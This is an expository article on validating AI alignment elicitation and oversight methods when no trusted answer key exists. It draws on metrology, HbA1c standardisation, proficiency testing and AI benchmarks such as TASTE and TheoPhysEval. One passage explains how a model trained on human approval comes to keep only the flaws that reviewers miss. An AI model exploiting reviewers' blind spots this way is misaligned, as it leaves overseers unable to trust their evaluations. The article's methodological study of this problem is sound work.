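# Validating alignment methods when no reference standard exists

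## What a reference standard does and why alignment tasks often lack one

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Part of this work is developing methods for elicitation and oversight. An elicitation method is meant to make a model reveal what it knows or show what it can do. Contrast-consistent search, for example, gives a language model the same statement twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It then searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, without being given the correct answers. An oversight method is a procedure people use to judge or supervise a model's work, often with help from AI. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue over a claim and a person judges the point that decides the dispute.

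Such methods need testing before anyone relies on them, usually against gold labels, which are answers that the testers treat as correct. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used gold labels to score several elicitation methods, partly on school mathematics problems that each came with one correct and one incorrect solution. They also point out that people want these methods for tasks beyond human ability, where nobody would have the labels and a method's failure may therefore go unnoticed.

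Suppose a team has a method that classifies research arguments as sound or fatally flawed. One such argument might be that a certain experiment shows a model to be honest. The team applies the method to 1,000 arguments it cares about, but has no trusted answer key for them. How can the team find out how many of the classifications are wrong?

### Errors that repetition shows and errors that it hides

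Metrology, the science of measurement, has carefully defined terms for what a reference standard does. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which has eight international organisations as members, maintains the *International vocabulary of metrology* (VIM) and a set of guides to uncertainty (GUM).

Metrologists start from the measurand, which JCGM's entry for *measurand* defines as the quantity that someone intends to measure. An earlier edition defined it as the quantity subject to measurement, and the two can differ. A steel rod is longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C, so if the measurand is its length at 20 °C, a reading taken in a 23 °C room needs a correction. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* explains in a commentary on the change that analysts must therefore decide what they are measuring before they begin. The team's measurand might be the share of fatally flawed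 arguments that the method marks as flawed. The share of arguments on which the method agrees with some reviewers is much easier to obtain, but it is a different quantity.

A reference standard is an object, procedure or set of answers that people trust enough to measure other methods' errors against. (Metrologists often use the term more narrowly; JCGM defines it as the standard that an organisation designates for calibrating its other standards.) One of JCGM's examples of a measurement standard is a one-kilogram mass with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms, which becomes part of the uncertainty of every result that depends on the mass. Gold labels serve as reference standards in AI research, but they seldom come with a stated uncertainty.

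A reference standard makes it possible to estimate systematic error, which repetition alone cannot show. Random error varies unpredictably between repeats, as when a reviewer passes an argument on Monday and rejects the same argument on Friday. JCGM defines it relative to the average of infinitely many repeats, so a laboratory can estimate its size from its own readings. Systematic error does not average out, and JCGM defines bias as an estimate of it. A reviewer who never notices faulty statistics will pass the same bad arguments on both days, and because the reviewer's record will not show the problem, estimating the bias requires a value from outside that record.

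JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) describes uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after a measurement. Standard uncertainty expresses that doubt as one standard deviation, according to the entry for *standard uncertainty* by IUPAC, the international union of chemists. A standard uncertainty calculated only from scatter can mislead, because it leaves out any error the measurements share. Suppose 20% of the team's arguments are fatally flawed, and several reviewers each estimate the percentage. They all overlook the same kind of statistical flaw, so their estimates centre on 14%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If their remaining errors are independent, the average of *n* estimates has a standard uncertainty from scatter of 4/√*n* points, which is 2 points for four reviewers and 0.4 points for a hundred. The bias is −6 points in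 both cases, so the average from a hundred reviewers will be very close to 14%, and its error will be about fifteen times the uncertainty calculated from their scatter. This is why *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends independent measurements with different instruments or physical principles over further repeats with the same instrument.

JCGM defines verification as providing objective evidence that something meets specified requirements. Validation also requires that those requirements be adequate for an intended use. JCGM gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. This takes a separate validation because serum differs from water. By the same reasoning, good results on school mathematics validate an elicitation method only for school mathematics, and the team with the thousand arguments still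 has to validate the method for those arguments.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some tasks in AI research have a readily available reference standard. For example, a proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls tasks crisp when people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

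A lack of clear criteria does little harm by itself. Nobody can write down exact rules for whether a photograph contains a bus, yet people answer the question reliably, and their answers make good labels. Human labels are less reliable on what Bowkis and colleagues call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Because the errors are systematic, recruiting more judges will not remove them.

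They argue that alignment research is full of such tasks, and the reason is structural. A developer who wants a more capable model can run a benchmark, change the training and run the benchmark again. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model will act against people's intentions once it is in use, and cannot find out by putting it where it could do serious harm. So researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes of internal activity and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much a result on the substitute reveals about the model in use, and that judgement is the fuzzy part. (Errors in such judgements also tend to go together, which makes the evidence hard to add up.)

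Much of the evidence that human judgement fails on hard-to-supervise tasks comes from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. This shows that a whole expert community can agree and be wrong, but it is weaker evidence about any particular alignment task. A task is hard to supervise if human judgement on it is systematically flawed, and confirming this requires answers better than those judgements. Physicists eventually got such answers from experiment. Where none exist yet, it is reasonable to suspect that a task is hard to supervise, but a validator can test that suspicion only on comparable tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of these: tasks that a specialist can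 judge and a non-specialist cannot, and finished research problems whose results appeared after a model's training data ends.

 

Their other point about physics still holds despite this objection. Being wrong about the aether did little harm, and later experiments exposed the mistake. But an over-optimistic safety assessment may lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

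### Four ways to lack an answer key

Researchers use the phrase "no ground truth" for situations that call for quite different work.

Sometimes correct labels can be obtained but are expensive. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives cost as one reason evaluators use metrics that need no reference answers. If specialists could settle each of the team's arguments in a week, for example, the team could define its target, pay for labels on a random sample and check those labels for mistakes. If the sample contained 100 flawed arguments and the method caught 80, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a standard uncertainty of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points.

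Labels may also exist but contain errors, in which case the team has to test the labels before testing the method. *SoundnessBench* (2026) addresses a similar problem, testing whether language models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. Its labels derive from reviews at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and for a subset of proposals it adds the judgements of experts who saw only the proposal. Against the experts' labels, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B recognised 5.4% of the low-soundness proposals and all of the high-soundness ones under a standard prompt. Under a more aggressive prompt, the figures were 55.6% and 74.4%. How reliable these figures are depends on how often the labels are wrong and whether the model and the labellers make the same mistakes. *SoundnessBench* also restricts the test to proposals on which both sets of labels agree, which removes some errors but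 keeps any that reviewers and experts share.

More labelling will not settle a question on which experts disagree and nobody's verdict has authority, such as which research ideas are worth pursuing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) changes what is measured. It scores how closely AI agents' choices match what a research community later published, and explicitly does not treat the match as a measure of scientific merit. A team facing such a question has to define a target that has an answer, such as the verdict of a named panel after discussion, and report how much the panel's members differed. It can also calculate a consensus value from their judgements, provided it knows how such values can be wrong.

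Finally, a correct answer may exist that no human can recognise. Bowkis and colleagues raise the possibility that arguments about the safety of far more capable systems could rest on concepts people cannot follow. Human labels cannot provide a reference standard in this case, however many are collected, so the team has to rely on indirect evidence. It can test its method on proxy tasks with known answers and on models trained to have a known behaviour. It can also check whether unrelated methods agree, ask other laboratories to repeat the tests, and combine the results with an uncertainty estimate that allows for shared errors.

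The thousand arguments may include all four situations, so the team would benefit from sorting them first. The sorting will be imperfect because reviewers can't distinguish an argument whose flaw none of them can see from a sound argument with an uncontroversial label.

### What metrology offers, and where the comparison breaks

Metrology is useful here because metrologists do not have the true answers either. JCGM notes that a reference value can be a true value, which is unknown, or a conventional value, which is known. Much of metrologists' work is assigning a defensible value and uncertainty to a quantity that nobody can look up. The 2023 guide also counts some essentially computational processes as measurement, so a model's error rate is not an unusual subject for it.

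AI evaluation has borrowed little of this so far. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the field's results as largely impossible to compare, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that current approaches to measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Metrologists have begun to take an interest in AI. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a workshop on AI and uncertainty in November 2025.

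One technical mismatch is that "sound" and "flawed" are classes, which metrologists call nominal properties, while the GUM deals almost entirely with quantities, as *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) observes. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went out for voting in April 2026, adds a chapter on nominal properties and the uncertainty of assigning them. The team can do much of its work without waiting for the new edition, because the proportion of flawed arguments that a method catches is a quantity.

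A more serious difference is that a model, unlike an instrument, can adapt to the test. Training a model on human approval favours whatever reviewers accept, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers miss. There is no simple way to correct for this, as there is when a voltmeter lowers the voltage of the battery it is connected to and a technician who knows the internal resistances can calculate the undisturbed value.

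Suppose 200 of the thousand arguments are flawed, half of them obviously and half subtly, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 110 of the 200, or 55%. Training against the reviewers' verdicts tends to remove those 110. If it does, 90 flawed arguments remain, 80 of them subtly flawed, and a fresh panel with the same abilities would catch about 25 of the 90, or 28%. The reviewers are as good as before, but the 55% figure no longer applies to the remaining arguments. To correct it, the team would have to know how many subtle flaws remain, which it cannot learn from the reviewers who missed them.

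## Defining the target and testing the human labels

Before the team collects labels for its thousand arguments, it has to write down what would make a label correct. The target can be a property of the argument, such as that the conclusion does not follow from the evidence. It can also be the outcome of a procedure, such as the majority verdict of five named reviewers who each spend an hour on the argument.

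If all five reviewers overlook the same statistical mistake and pass the argument, their verdict is wrong about the property. But if the target is the panel's verdict, it is correct by definition, and a method that detects the mistake loses a point. Using a procedure as the target gives the team labels it can always obtain, but a high score then shows only that the method predicts the panel. That may be enough for a company that wants to save its reviewers' time. A company that wants to know whether a safety argument holds needs to use the property as the target and ask how often the panel misjudges it.

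Studies of "research taste", the ability to pick promising projects, show how much the choice of target can vary. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) defines taste as the ability to predict citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. Mahajan and colleagues found that the models they tested did this poorly, and they suspect that the proxy is flawed. *IdeaTaste* uses what a research community went on to publish, while *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and none of the three would show whether it can recognise research that makes AI safer.

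### How much detail a definition needs

A definition can leave room for more than one true value. JCGM defines definitional uncertainty as the part of a measurement's uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the measurand. If the definition of the steel rod's length allows any temperature from 20 to 23 °C, the length of a one-metre rod can vary by about 35 micrometres. A better instrument cannot reduce this range, so definitional uncertainty is the smallest uncertainty that any measurement of that measurand can achieve.

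*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach et al., 2024) describes two ways an evaluation task can be incomplete. It can be ambiguous, giving too little information to settle on one interpretation, or vague, leaving unclear where to draw the line. "Does this experiment show that the model is honest?" is ambiguous because it could mean honest in the experiment or honest in general.

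"Fatally flawed" is vague. Suppose 160 of the thousand arguments are beyond repair and another 40 contain a mistake that one further analysis might fix. The share of flawed arguments is then between 16% and 20%, depending on how many of the 40 the definition includes, and labeling all thousand would not narrow the range. If the team treats every value in the range as equally plausible, the standard uncertainty is 4/√12, or about 1.2 percentage points. Adding a sentence to the instructions, such as "count a flaw as fatal if correcting it could reverse the conclusion", would remove much of this uncertainty.

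### Haemoglobin A1c

An inexact definition of haemoglobin A1c (HbA1c) was useful for measurement before an exact one existed. HbA1c is haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, with glucose bound to it. Because the glucose attaches gradually, doctors use the proportion of HbA1c to estimate a diabetic patient's average blood glucose over the preceding months.

American laboratories harmonised their HbA1c tests through a programme called NGSP, which certifies methods whose results match those of a designated comparison method. The programme ties that method to the one used in the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT). This let laboratories compare their results with each other's and with the trial's. Harmonisation did not establish whether the comparison method measured only HbA1c. Japan and Sweden had their own comparison methods.

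The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) set up a working group in 1995 to standardise the HbA1c test worldwide. According to NGSP's *International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) Standardization of HbA1c*, the group defined HbA1c by its structure, as haemoglobin with glucose irreversibly attached to the first amino acid of one or both beta chains. For calibration, it mixed pure HbA1c with pure HbA0, which lacks that glucose. It also developed two reference methods, in which an enzyme cuts the haemoglobin into fragments and an instrument measures the relevant fragments with and without glucose. The IFCC approved these methods in July 2001.

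The new values were consistently 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower than the American ones. With both in per cent, a straight line relates the two scales:

NGSP = 0.9148 × IFCC + 2.152

The conversion equations put a patient at 5.3% on the IFCC scale at 7% on the American scale, 6.6% on the Japanese and 6.1% on the Swedish. Laboratories within a country could agree closely while the countries differed by almost a percentage point, and all three national scales gave results that were too high by the IFCC's definition. For blood containing no HbA1c, the line relating the American and IFCC scales extrapolates to an American result of about 2%, which suggests that the older American method also counted something else.

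If accuracy were the only concern, the IFCC's values should have replaced the others. But the DCCT and a British trial, the UKPDS, had linked results on the older scale to patient outcomes, and doctors' treatment goals came from those trials. NGSP describes the choice as between results based on accuracy and results that relate directly to clinical outcomes. A patient whose result dropped from 7% to 5.3% because of the change in scale might also have thought her diabetes had improved.

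Both scales remained in use. In 2007 the IFCC recommended millimoles per mole as the unit for its values, so 5.3% became 53, which was hard to confuse with a percentage on the older scale. The official consensus was to report both scales with an estimate of average glucose, but each country decided for itself, and the United States kept its percentages. The IFCC network became a second reference point for the American programme, which continues to monitor whether the equation relating their results holds.

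A team validating an alignment method may face the same choice. A crude reviewer score that had predicted which models later caused incidents would be worth keeping even after someone produced a better definition of "flawed". The diabetes specialists could keep both scales because the two ranked blood samples in nearly the same order, so one equation converts between them. Converting HbA1c into average glucose works less well. In a study of 507 people, the best straight line accounted for 84% of the variation. Two ways of labelling arguments may differ far more than that, and if they disagree about *which* arguments are flawed, no equation can convert one into the other. Alignment researchers also rarely have an outcome study like the DCCT. Without one, they have no established link between a score and later outcomes to preserve, which is a good reason to define the property as exactly as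 possible from the start.

### Questions with more than one defensible answer

Even with a careful definition, a competent reviewer could defend either verdict on some arguments. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine how such items affect the validation of language models that rate other models' output. Evaluators usually collect several human ratings for each item, combine them into one gold label and prefer the judge model that matches these labels most often. Each rater must pick one option, which is called forced choice. The alternative is to ask each rater for a response set, which contains every option they find reasonable.

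Comparing forced choices and comparing response sets can favor different models, because people and models may choose differently when two verdicts are defensible. Suppose 60 of 100 arguments have one defensible verdict and the other 40 have two. The human reviewers choose "sound" for those 40. Model A identifies the same defensible verdicts as the reviewers for all 100 arguments but chooses "flawed" for the 40, so it matches 60 of their forced choices. Model B gets 10 of the 60 clear cases wrong and chooses "sound" for the 40, so it matches 90. The usual procedure, which compares forced choices, selects model B. If the reviewers and models report response sets instead, model A matches on all 100 arguments and model B on at most 90.

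Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot in general reveal the underlying response sets, even if raters never make mistakes. The exception is a task that lets raters report when both answers are reasonable, for instance by instructing them to choose "Maybe" in those cases. In their simulations, one rating per item with this option was enough to select judge models as good as those selected with three ratings per item without it. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that the standard approach selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The typical loss may be much smaller, but adding the option takes little effort.

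### Repeat ratings and second panels

The easiest way to test a label is to ask the same reviewer to rate the item again a month later, which exposes random error. If two reviewers each give the same verdict both times but differ from each other, they probably have a real disagreement that more careful reading will not remove. One rating per item cannot distinguish random error from real disagreement. It can also misrepresent the reviewers as a group. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, yes-or-no decisions based on a single rating differed from those of the whole rater population on 30% of items.

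A second panel that has not seen the first panel's verdicts provides a stronger test. *SoundnessBench* shows how to use one by scoring the same model predictions on the same proposals twice, first against labels from conference reviews and then against its experts' labels. Any change in the score therefore comes from the labels. If a method's ranking depends on which panel supplied the labels, the ranking is not yet worth reporting.

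Baig and colleagues designed *TASTE* to include a second panel. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The four first worked alone, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues could then compare each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion.

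Before discussion, the researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, hardly better than a coin toss. After discussion, the two pairs agreed on 49%, so discussion did not improve agreement overall. Among preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but this could easily be chance, since there were only 76 such comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

Recordings of the discussions help to explain the low agreement. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Better instructions and more time could fix most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which experiments might one day settle. In 21% the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and there may be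 no correct answer to find. (The remainder were ambiguities about the question and other causes.)

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after discussion. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on 77% of them. For many pairs, no other single researcher had scored both proposals, so they drew a score for each proposal from the opposing pair and compared the two. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. This filtering gives cleaner labels but an easier target because it removes the close calls, so a team choosing between two similar proposals can't rely on the 77% figure.

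The panel also had only six minutes per proposal (ninety minutes for five questions with three proposals each), plus four for discussion. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. A second panel from the same community will catch misreadings, but it will probably share that community's mistakes.

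Raw agreement can look impressive for another reason, which is that one answer is much more common than the other. If 80% of the team's arguments are sound, two reviewers who each pass 80% of them at random will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If reviewers agree on 80% of the arguments and would agree on 68% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

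### What a match rate implies

Suppose a method gives the right answer to a two-way question with probability *a*, and a label is right with probability *r*. The two match when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the match rate is

*m* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

which rearranges to

2*m* − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*r* − 1)

Each bracketed term is an accuracy rescaled so that guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. Label errors therefore pull every method's score towards 50%.

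To apply this to *TASTE*, we assume for the moment that each pair has a better proposal and that the label and the second researcher are equally likely to identify it. A match rate of 77% gives (2*r* − 1)² = 0.54, so 2*r* − 1 is about 0.735 and *r* is about 87%. A method that was always right would then match only about 87% of the labels. The equation has a second solution, about 13%, because two people who are each right 13% of the time on a two-way choice agree as often as two who are each right 87% of the time. Choosing 87% requires a reason, from outside the agreement data, to think the researchers do better than chance.

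Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, matched the labels on 60% of pairs. Under the same assumptions, the model's accuracy *a* satisfies 2*a* − 1 = 0.20/0.735, so it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. This estimate changes little if the labels and the second researchers are not equally accurate. If the labels were right 95% of the time, the second researchers would have to be right 80% of the time to match them on 77% of pairs, and the model's accuracy would be 61%. If the labels were right only 80% of the time, the model's accuracy would be 67%.

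Sampling error is a bigger problem. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a 60% match rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or about 5 points. Correcting for label errors means dividing by 0.735, so the standard error of the model's estimated accuracy is 7 points, even if *r* is known exactly. Under random guessing, the standard error of the match rate is 5.2 points, so 60% is 1.9 standard errors above chance. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairs come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in ten pairs.

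Fable 5 was also the highest scorer of the 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one reached 60%. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5's result as narrowly above chance, but even that seems generous given that it was the best of 19. The model's score did rise from 48% to 60% as they let it reason for longer, which is further evidence of a real ability.

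The other 18 models all scored within two standard errors of chance, the lowest at about 41%. They included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. A score reliably below 50% would mean that a model's choices tended to go against the researchers' preferences, but with 92 pairs, guessing is an unlikely explanation only once the score falls to about 40%.

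Some of the shortfall may come from the definition of the target. The researchers and the models received the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still gave this a lot of weight when comparing two answers to one question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the match rate on these comparisons rose by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

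### Auditing the answer key

An error audit checks whether individual labels are right. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show in *TheoPhysEval* why this matters even for questions with definite answers. They collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists who had already solved them, and had five AI systems attempt them. At first they thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several problems wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's. With web access, the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

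An automated check after the final runs found that two of the same 50 problems left a convention unspecified, and the answer key now allows for the different conventions the models chose. The one problem GPT-6 Astra never solved requires an equation that would produce a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues concede that its solution "involves some play on the terms in the prompt". Other physics tests have had more serious flaws. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading benchmarks and found broken evaluations, with models already close to the maximum score.

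Numerical answers make audits of this kind especially productive. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, while two independent mistakes in a long calculation almost never produce the same number. If *q* is the chance that two wrong answers coincide, the match rate becomes

*m* = *ar* + *q*(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

If *q* is near zero, a method that is right 98% of the time would score about 88% against a key that is right 90% of the time. Most of its apparent failures would be errors in the key, and nearly all its matches would be correct answers. On a two-way question *q* is 1, so a match is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. This is one reason to ask reviewers to name the flaw in an argument as well as give a verdict, since two people who independently point to the same faulty step are less likely to have agreed by luck.

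However, checking only the mismatches biases the method's score upward. Each correction to the key can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, and nobody examines the questions where the method and the key give the same wrong answer. The risk of such shared errors is probably small for the physics problems, but some specialists used AI tools to solve their own problems, and a specialist and a model could rely on the same faulty formula in the literature. An auditor should therefore also check a random sample of the matches, without knowing which answer came from the key.

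### Errors that the labels and the method share

The calculation for *TASTE* assumed independent errors, which is hard to justify when the judges have similar training and the model has learned from the writing of people like them. If *c* is the covariance between the method being right and the label being right, the match rate on two-way questions becomes

*m* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) + 2*c*

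When the method and the label tend to be wrong on the same questions, *c* is positive and the match rate overstates the method's accuracy. The team can't estimate *c* because doing so requires correct answers, which it doesn't have.

Suppose researchers agree on 77% of pairs, but on 20% of pairs a widely held but mistaken belief leads all of them to prefer the worse proposal. They must then agree on 57 of every 80 remaining pairs, or 71%. If their errors on those pairs are independent, each researcher is right on about 83% of them, and on only 66% of all pairs.

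The accuracy of a model that matches the labels on 60% of pairs then depends on whether it holds the same mistaken belief.

| Assumption | Accuracy of each researcher | Accuracy of a model with a 60% match rate |
|---|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 87% | 64% |
| 20% of pairs mislead every researcher, and also the model | 66% | 40% |
| 20% of pairs mislead every researcher, but never the model | 66% | 91% |

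The agreement data are identical in all three rows. Adding more researchers from the same community would reduce the sampling error but would not determine which row is right. Methods that estimate accuracy from several judges can relax some of these assumptions, but they require other assumptions instead.

Shared errors can also reverse a comparison between two methods. Of the team's thousand arguments, 200 are flawed, and in the earlier example the reviewers caught 110 of them. Suppose the reviewers never reject a sound argument. A method that flags exactly the 200 flawed arguments scores 91%, because the 90 flaws the reviewers missed are counted as false alarms. A method that copies the reviewers' verdicts scores 100%. An audit of the 90 disagreements would reveal which method is better, provided that reviewers can recognise a flaw they missed once the method has pointed it out. The physicists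 could do that with their own solutions. The team would have to test whether safety reviewers can do the same with subtle flaws.

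## How metrology assigns a reference value and its uncertainty

In a proficiency test, an organiser sends portions of one material to many laboratories, which might each measure its lead content. The organiser scores their results against a reference value, which chemists call the assigned value. Nobody can look up the true amount of lead, so the organiser has to produce this value and state its uncertainty.

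### Six routes to a reference value

*The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) describes six ways to assign a reference value. One is for the organiser to pay a reference laboratory to measure the material by a method with a small enough uncertainty. The value then applies to the exact material that participants receive, but the laboratory may need a costly investigation to show that its method works on that material. For the team with the thousand arguments, the equivalent would be to have a group of specialists spend a week on each argument and rerun its analyses.

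A certified reference material saves this work because it comes with a certified value and uncertainty. The organiser can hand out the material and use that value immediately. However, such materials are often too scarce or expensive to distribute regularly, and participants may recognise one and infer the answer. (Public benchmarks have a similar weakness, since a model's training data may have included the answers.) Thompson and colleagues add that proficiency tests are most valuable where reference materials are scarce, so this option tends to be unavailable for the most valuable tests.

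If the organiser has only a little certified material, a laboratory can measure the test material alongside it, in random order within a single run, and calibrate with the certified values. The team could similarly mix arguments with known verdicts into the thousand and use the reviewers' errors on them to correct the overall results. Both methods require the known and unknown items to be alike. Thompson and colleagues warn that this is hard to establish, and that any difference requires an extra term in the uncertainty whose size is also hard to determine.

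Formulation means adding a known amount of a substance to a base material that contains none. This works well for liquids in which the substance dissolves. In solids it may mix unevenly. It may also bind more loosely than it would in nature, which would make it easier to extract and make laboratories look better than they are. Similarly, the team could insert known errors into sound arguments, but it would need arguments that it knows to be free of other flaws, and an inserted error, like an added substance, may be easier to detect than one a researcher made without noticing.

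The remaining two routes rely on consensus. In one, a few expert laboratories measure the material carefully by recognised reference methods until they agree. They check each other's work, which helps to prevent gross errors. This route suits quantities defined by a procedure, but it takes about as much effort as certifying a reference material. If the experts use a routine procedure instead, their results will on average be no better than those of most participants. Similarly, senior researchers on a panel will on average judge arguments no better than most other readers if they read them as quickly.

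Most organisers use the consensus of the participants as the reference value. It costs little, and participants tend to accept it because no laboratory has a higher status than the others. Thompson and colleagues report that, in long experience, consensus values are usually very close to those from the other routes. The disadvantage is that if most participants are biased in the same direction, the reference value is too, and a laboratory with an unbiased result may get a bad score. Thompson and colleagues consider such undetected bias rare "except in small populations using the same method".

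That exception matters for alignment research because reviewers from one research community, or language models with similar training, may amount to a small population using the same method. The good record of consensus values also comes from measurements that chemists could check another way, so it is weaker evidence about tasks that can't be checked another way.

To calculate a participant consensus, the organiser first removes plainly invalid results, such as those in the wrong units, and extreme outliers, for example those more than 50% from the median. If the remaining results form a single, roughly symmetrical peak of acceptable width, the organiser uses a robust mean, which gives less weight to distant results. Two substantial peaks suggest that the laboratories fall into groups that disagree. The organiser may then choose one peak only if independent information, such as details of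 the laboratories' methods, shows that it is correct. Otherwise, Thompson and colleagues advise against calculating a consensus or giving scores for that round.

These routes have changed little since 2006. *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* (BSI, 2022), the British edition of ISO 13528, has sections on five of them and on comparing the chosen value with an independent one, but none specifically on direct comparison. ISO (2026) has since issued a three-page amendment.

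A companion standard, ISO/IEC 17043, covers the competence of organisations that run proficiency tests. According to Middlebrook's *ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2023), the new edition is less demanding in two respects: organisers must consider traceability and uncertainty only "where applicable" when they determine the value, and they no longer have to document why they used a consensus. The transition period for the new edition, announced in ILAC's *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2023), ended on 31 May 2026. A team validating an alignment method would do well to document its reason anyway, since readers will want to know whether it chose consensus because it was the best method or because it took the least effort.

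### Traceability

BMTA's *Uncertainty of Measurement* (2015) explains traceability with a thermometer. Its owner checks its accuracy against a better-characterised thermometer, which has itself been compared with a better one, and so on back to an agreed reference. Each comparison adds uncertainty. If three independent steps contribute 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 °C, the total is √(0.01² + 0.03² + 0.1²), or about 0.105 °C, nearly all of it from the 0.1 °C step.

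The reference at the end of the chain determines how useful traceability is. Labels for formal proofs can trace back to a proof checker. A chain for the label "fatally flawed" might run from cheap labels to a specialist's verdicts, and then to those of a named panel. Tracing labels to the same panel would make results from different teams comparable, as the American programme did for HbA1c, but it would not show that the panel is right.

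Chemists disagree about how much weight to give traceability. Thompson argues in *A new focus for quality in chemical measurement* that undue emphasis on it has become counterproductive. Thompson and colleagues had earlier pointed out that laboratories' results should agree if each has established traceability properly, so the scatter of the results tests whether they succeeded. The argument is weaker for alignment than for chemistry, because reviewers with no common reference can still agree by sharing a mistake.

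### Scoring a laboratory

Thompson and colleagues recommend a single type of score. If a laboratory reports *x* and the reference value is *x*ₐ, then

*z* = (*x* − *x*ₐ) / σₚ

Here σₚ is the standard uncertainty that would be good enough for the measurements' purpose. A laboratory that reports 10.9 when the reference value is 10.3 and σₚ is 0.2 has a *z*-score of 3. About 95% of scores fall between −2 and 2 if a laboratory is unbiased and its standard deviation equals σₚ. A score below −3 or above 3 is a reason to look for the cause of the deviation.

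Some organisers set σₚ equal to the scatter of the participants' own results. About 95% of participants then get an acceptable score in every round, however poor their measurements are. Such scores show which laboratories differ from the rest, but not whether any of them is good enough. The team should therefore decide in advance how large an error in a method's catch rate it can tolerate, without looking at how far existing methods differ.

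The reference value's uncertainty, *u*(*x*ₐ), also widens the spread of *z*-scores. If *u*²(*x*ₐ) is a tenth of σₚ², the scores spread by only about 5% more than they should, which Thompson and colleagues consider negligible. When the ratio is above a tenth, they advise marking scores as provisional, and when it exceeds a limit that the organiser sets between a tenth and a half, they advise issuing no scores. They also find the uncertainty of a participant consensus undesirably high with fewer than about 15 laboratories, and most alignment studies have fewer than that.

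### A comparison between national laboratories

National metrology institutes, such as NIST in the United States, test their measurements against each other in key comparisons. Under a 1999 international arrangement, the results show how closely each country's measurement standards agree with the others. CCQM's *Estimation of a consensus KCRV and associated Degrees of Equivalence* (2013) is guidance from the committee that oversees these comparisons in chemistry and biology. It covers cases where no independent reference value exists and the laboratories have to derive one from their own results.

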